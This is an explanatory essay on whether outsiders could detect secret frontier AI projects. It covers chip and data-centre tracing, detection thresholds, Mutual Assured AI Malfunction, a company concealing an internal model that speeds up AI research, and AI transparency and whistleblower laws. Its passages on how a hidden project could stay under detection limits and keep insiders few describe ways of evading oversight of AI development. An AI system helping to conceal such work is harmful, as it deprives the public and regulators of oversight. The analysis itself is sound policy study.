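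Yudkowsky was right that simple ideas can matter a lot. The transformer and DeepSeek's training method can both be described briefly. He was much less right about computing power. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says it mattered far more than Yudkowsky had realised. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning improved faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson. AI does now speed up AI research, as he predicted, but METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had only roughly doubled in speed, which is far short of a takeover in weeks.

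Hanson can point to GPT-4, which OpenAI's Sam Altman described as the product of hundreds of small improvements. But these improvements have accumulated in a handful of companies that increasingly keep them private, rather than spreading through a broad market. In 2008 Hanson also wrote favorably about Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but modern models learned far more from internet text.

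None of this rules out a better idea that everyone has missed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes still takes seriously the scenario in which a small team's system goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent, because he expects a different, more brain-like kind of AI to replace today's language models and to need far less computing power. If he is right, the record of language models is poor evidence about what comes after them.

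Small groups can find useful ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important only prove useful at scale. A hidden group could make a discovery with a few chips, but with present methods it would need far more to turn that discovery into a leading model.

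### What outsiders can see

A state could get those chips, and some Americans want their government to try. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AI as capable as people. At a workshop, six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a median chance of 34% that a US government project would be the first to build an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Such a project would not necessarily be secret. But Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, assumes that China's best AI is already "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

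Chips are the best clue to a hidden AI system, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China with owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Any hidden cluster would therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and probably fewer, because a chip with no known owner is usually just missing from somebody's records.

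Researchers can also trace smaller sales. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each. The researchers could therefore find quite small quantities in the records, but they can't tell from those records how many shipments they missed.

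Large buildings are easier to spot than chips. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the biggest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes one case in which Epoch's researchers noticed that a site's turbines looked connected and that building work had nearly stopped. They combined this with posts by Elon Musk and concluded that 110,000 chips were running there. By November 2025, Epoch had located only about 15% of the world's AI computing power, but it had limited its search to large sites. According to The Washington Times (2025), another report gave the addresses, capacity and operators of 207 Chinese AI data centres.

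Staffing, financing and purchasing also leave traces. Scher thinks the number of people who matter to leading AI research is probably in the tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence service to notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. Borrowing, share sales and chip rentals show up in financial records. Military purchases can leave public records too. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on an analysis of thousands of documents about AI purchases that the Chinese military published over three years.

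### Would intelligence services find a large project?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could probably find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody were trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

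An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training usually achieves perhaps 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, 10,000 of them would perform

$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is somewhat more than outside estimates of what GPT-4 needed, so a site near the limit of detection could train a serious model, though hardly the world's best in 2026. The limit is also moving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After three years, the computing power that now takes 10 megawatts would need only about 2.4.

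The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more ambitious estimate for *AI 2040*, a scenario in which America and China agree to slow AI down. The group assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the US government carries out its side competently. According to the result quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so China's share would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

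To win, a covert project would have to progress fast enough as well as stay hidden. In the version of the scenario where China runs a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while open projects use about 100 million for AI research, or 200 times as many. The forecasters put the chance that it would do both at less than 10%. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that China might run one anyway, because the agreement would slow America down whether or not the secret project succeeded. The forecasters say members of their team had different intuitions about these questions. Their figures also assume a competently enforced agreement, which does not exist today.

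### Better methods on the same computers

The signs described so far all depend on the amount of equipment and the number of people involved. A developer that finds a better training method can get much more out of its existing computers without buying chips or changing the building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses DeepSeek's R1 as its example. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them, even though DeepSeek was a known company that published its work.

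Outsiders could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a government buying many chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service is racing for superintelligence. Such mistakes matter for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and argue that capable states would probably make such threats anyway. But a state that cannot tell a research breakthrough from a new cloud service might attack the wrong data centre, or fail to act against the right one.

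Published results fill part of the gap in outsiders' knowledge, since a proof or a test score is direct evidence of a system's ability. But outsiders see these results only if the developer chooses to release them.

### The known company with a hidden model

Many of the usual signs would not reveal a secret project at a company that everyone already watches. Its data centres are publicly known, and they look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or running an internal model that does research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay from 2025, argues that a company might keep quiet about a model that was rapidly improving AI itself, because it would want the model for research more than for sales. It might also fear theft, a government takeover, a public demand to stop, or that the news would make competitors speed up.

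The essay lists good objections: the company would need customers' data and investors' money, hundreds of employees would know, and foreign spies would probably find out. It answers mainly that AI workers could do much of those employees' work. By the simple formula for leaks, cutting the number of insiders tenfold cuts expected leaks tenfold. The company could also keep earning money from weaker models. The author thought such a secret jump somewhat unlikely but plausible.

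In the comments, a sceptic doubted that there would be a sudden jump and expected cheap rival models to reduce the value of being slightly ahead. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company but seem abrupt to outsiders. If the company released a model every six months while its research sped up, each release would be a bigger step than the last. In 2025 the author wrote that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but by late 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

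### Reasons to keep a model secret

The strongest argument for confidentiality is that somebody might steal the model's weights and run the finished model without repeating the research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and special forces operators. The report warned that attackers could steal models from today's top data centres or disable the sites for months at fairly low cost, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting weights from a determined state would take more security than anyone has yet achieved.

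The risk of misuse is another good reason to restrict a model that can break into computers. Copying is also a risk, since DeepSeek would presumably have matched o1 even sooner if OpenAI had published the model's full reasoning.

These are mostly reasons to guard weights, training methods and dangerous details. They are weaker reasons to hide that a model exists, how capable it is or what went wrong in tests. Hospitals and banks cannot prepare for an AI that finds security flaws if they have never heard of it. Legislators cannot decide whether research is moving too fast if they see only last year's models. A company that checks its own safety work also has an interest in the result. Announcing a capability helps rivals a little, but if the warnings about theft are right, the most worrying rivals may already know. Secrecy would then mainly keep the information from the public in the company's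 own country, as it did with the atomic bomb.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use of AI models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that they use only internally. They must also report on each new model when they release it. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

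New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, $10^{25}$ operations, which the imaginary 10,000-chip site would pass in about a month. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, which can be well before release. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. But the Act mainly concerns models placed on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers models that a company uses only for its own research. Kwon and Casper list this sort of ambiguity among the gaps in current rules, as well as the use of one-time assessments for systems that keep changing.

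| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on the gravest risks | The state's general employment law | Anyone who learns of a breach through work |

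California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who just trains the model may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The special protection applies to reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to giving documents to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU opened a confidential channel for reports about AI in November 2025, and its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

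A whistleblower also has to be believed. The essay on secret intelligence explosions points out that people might dismiss a post saying "our AI is massively speeding up research" as hype, and readers replied that the employee would need the model's outputs, logs or internal messages as proof. Scher suggests adding an incentive used in American financial regulation, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties the government collects. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. None of the three AI laws offers a reward, and they would do little to expose a secret state programme, since the EU's Act exempts military and national-security uses and a government hiding a project would not report it.
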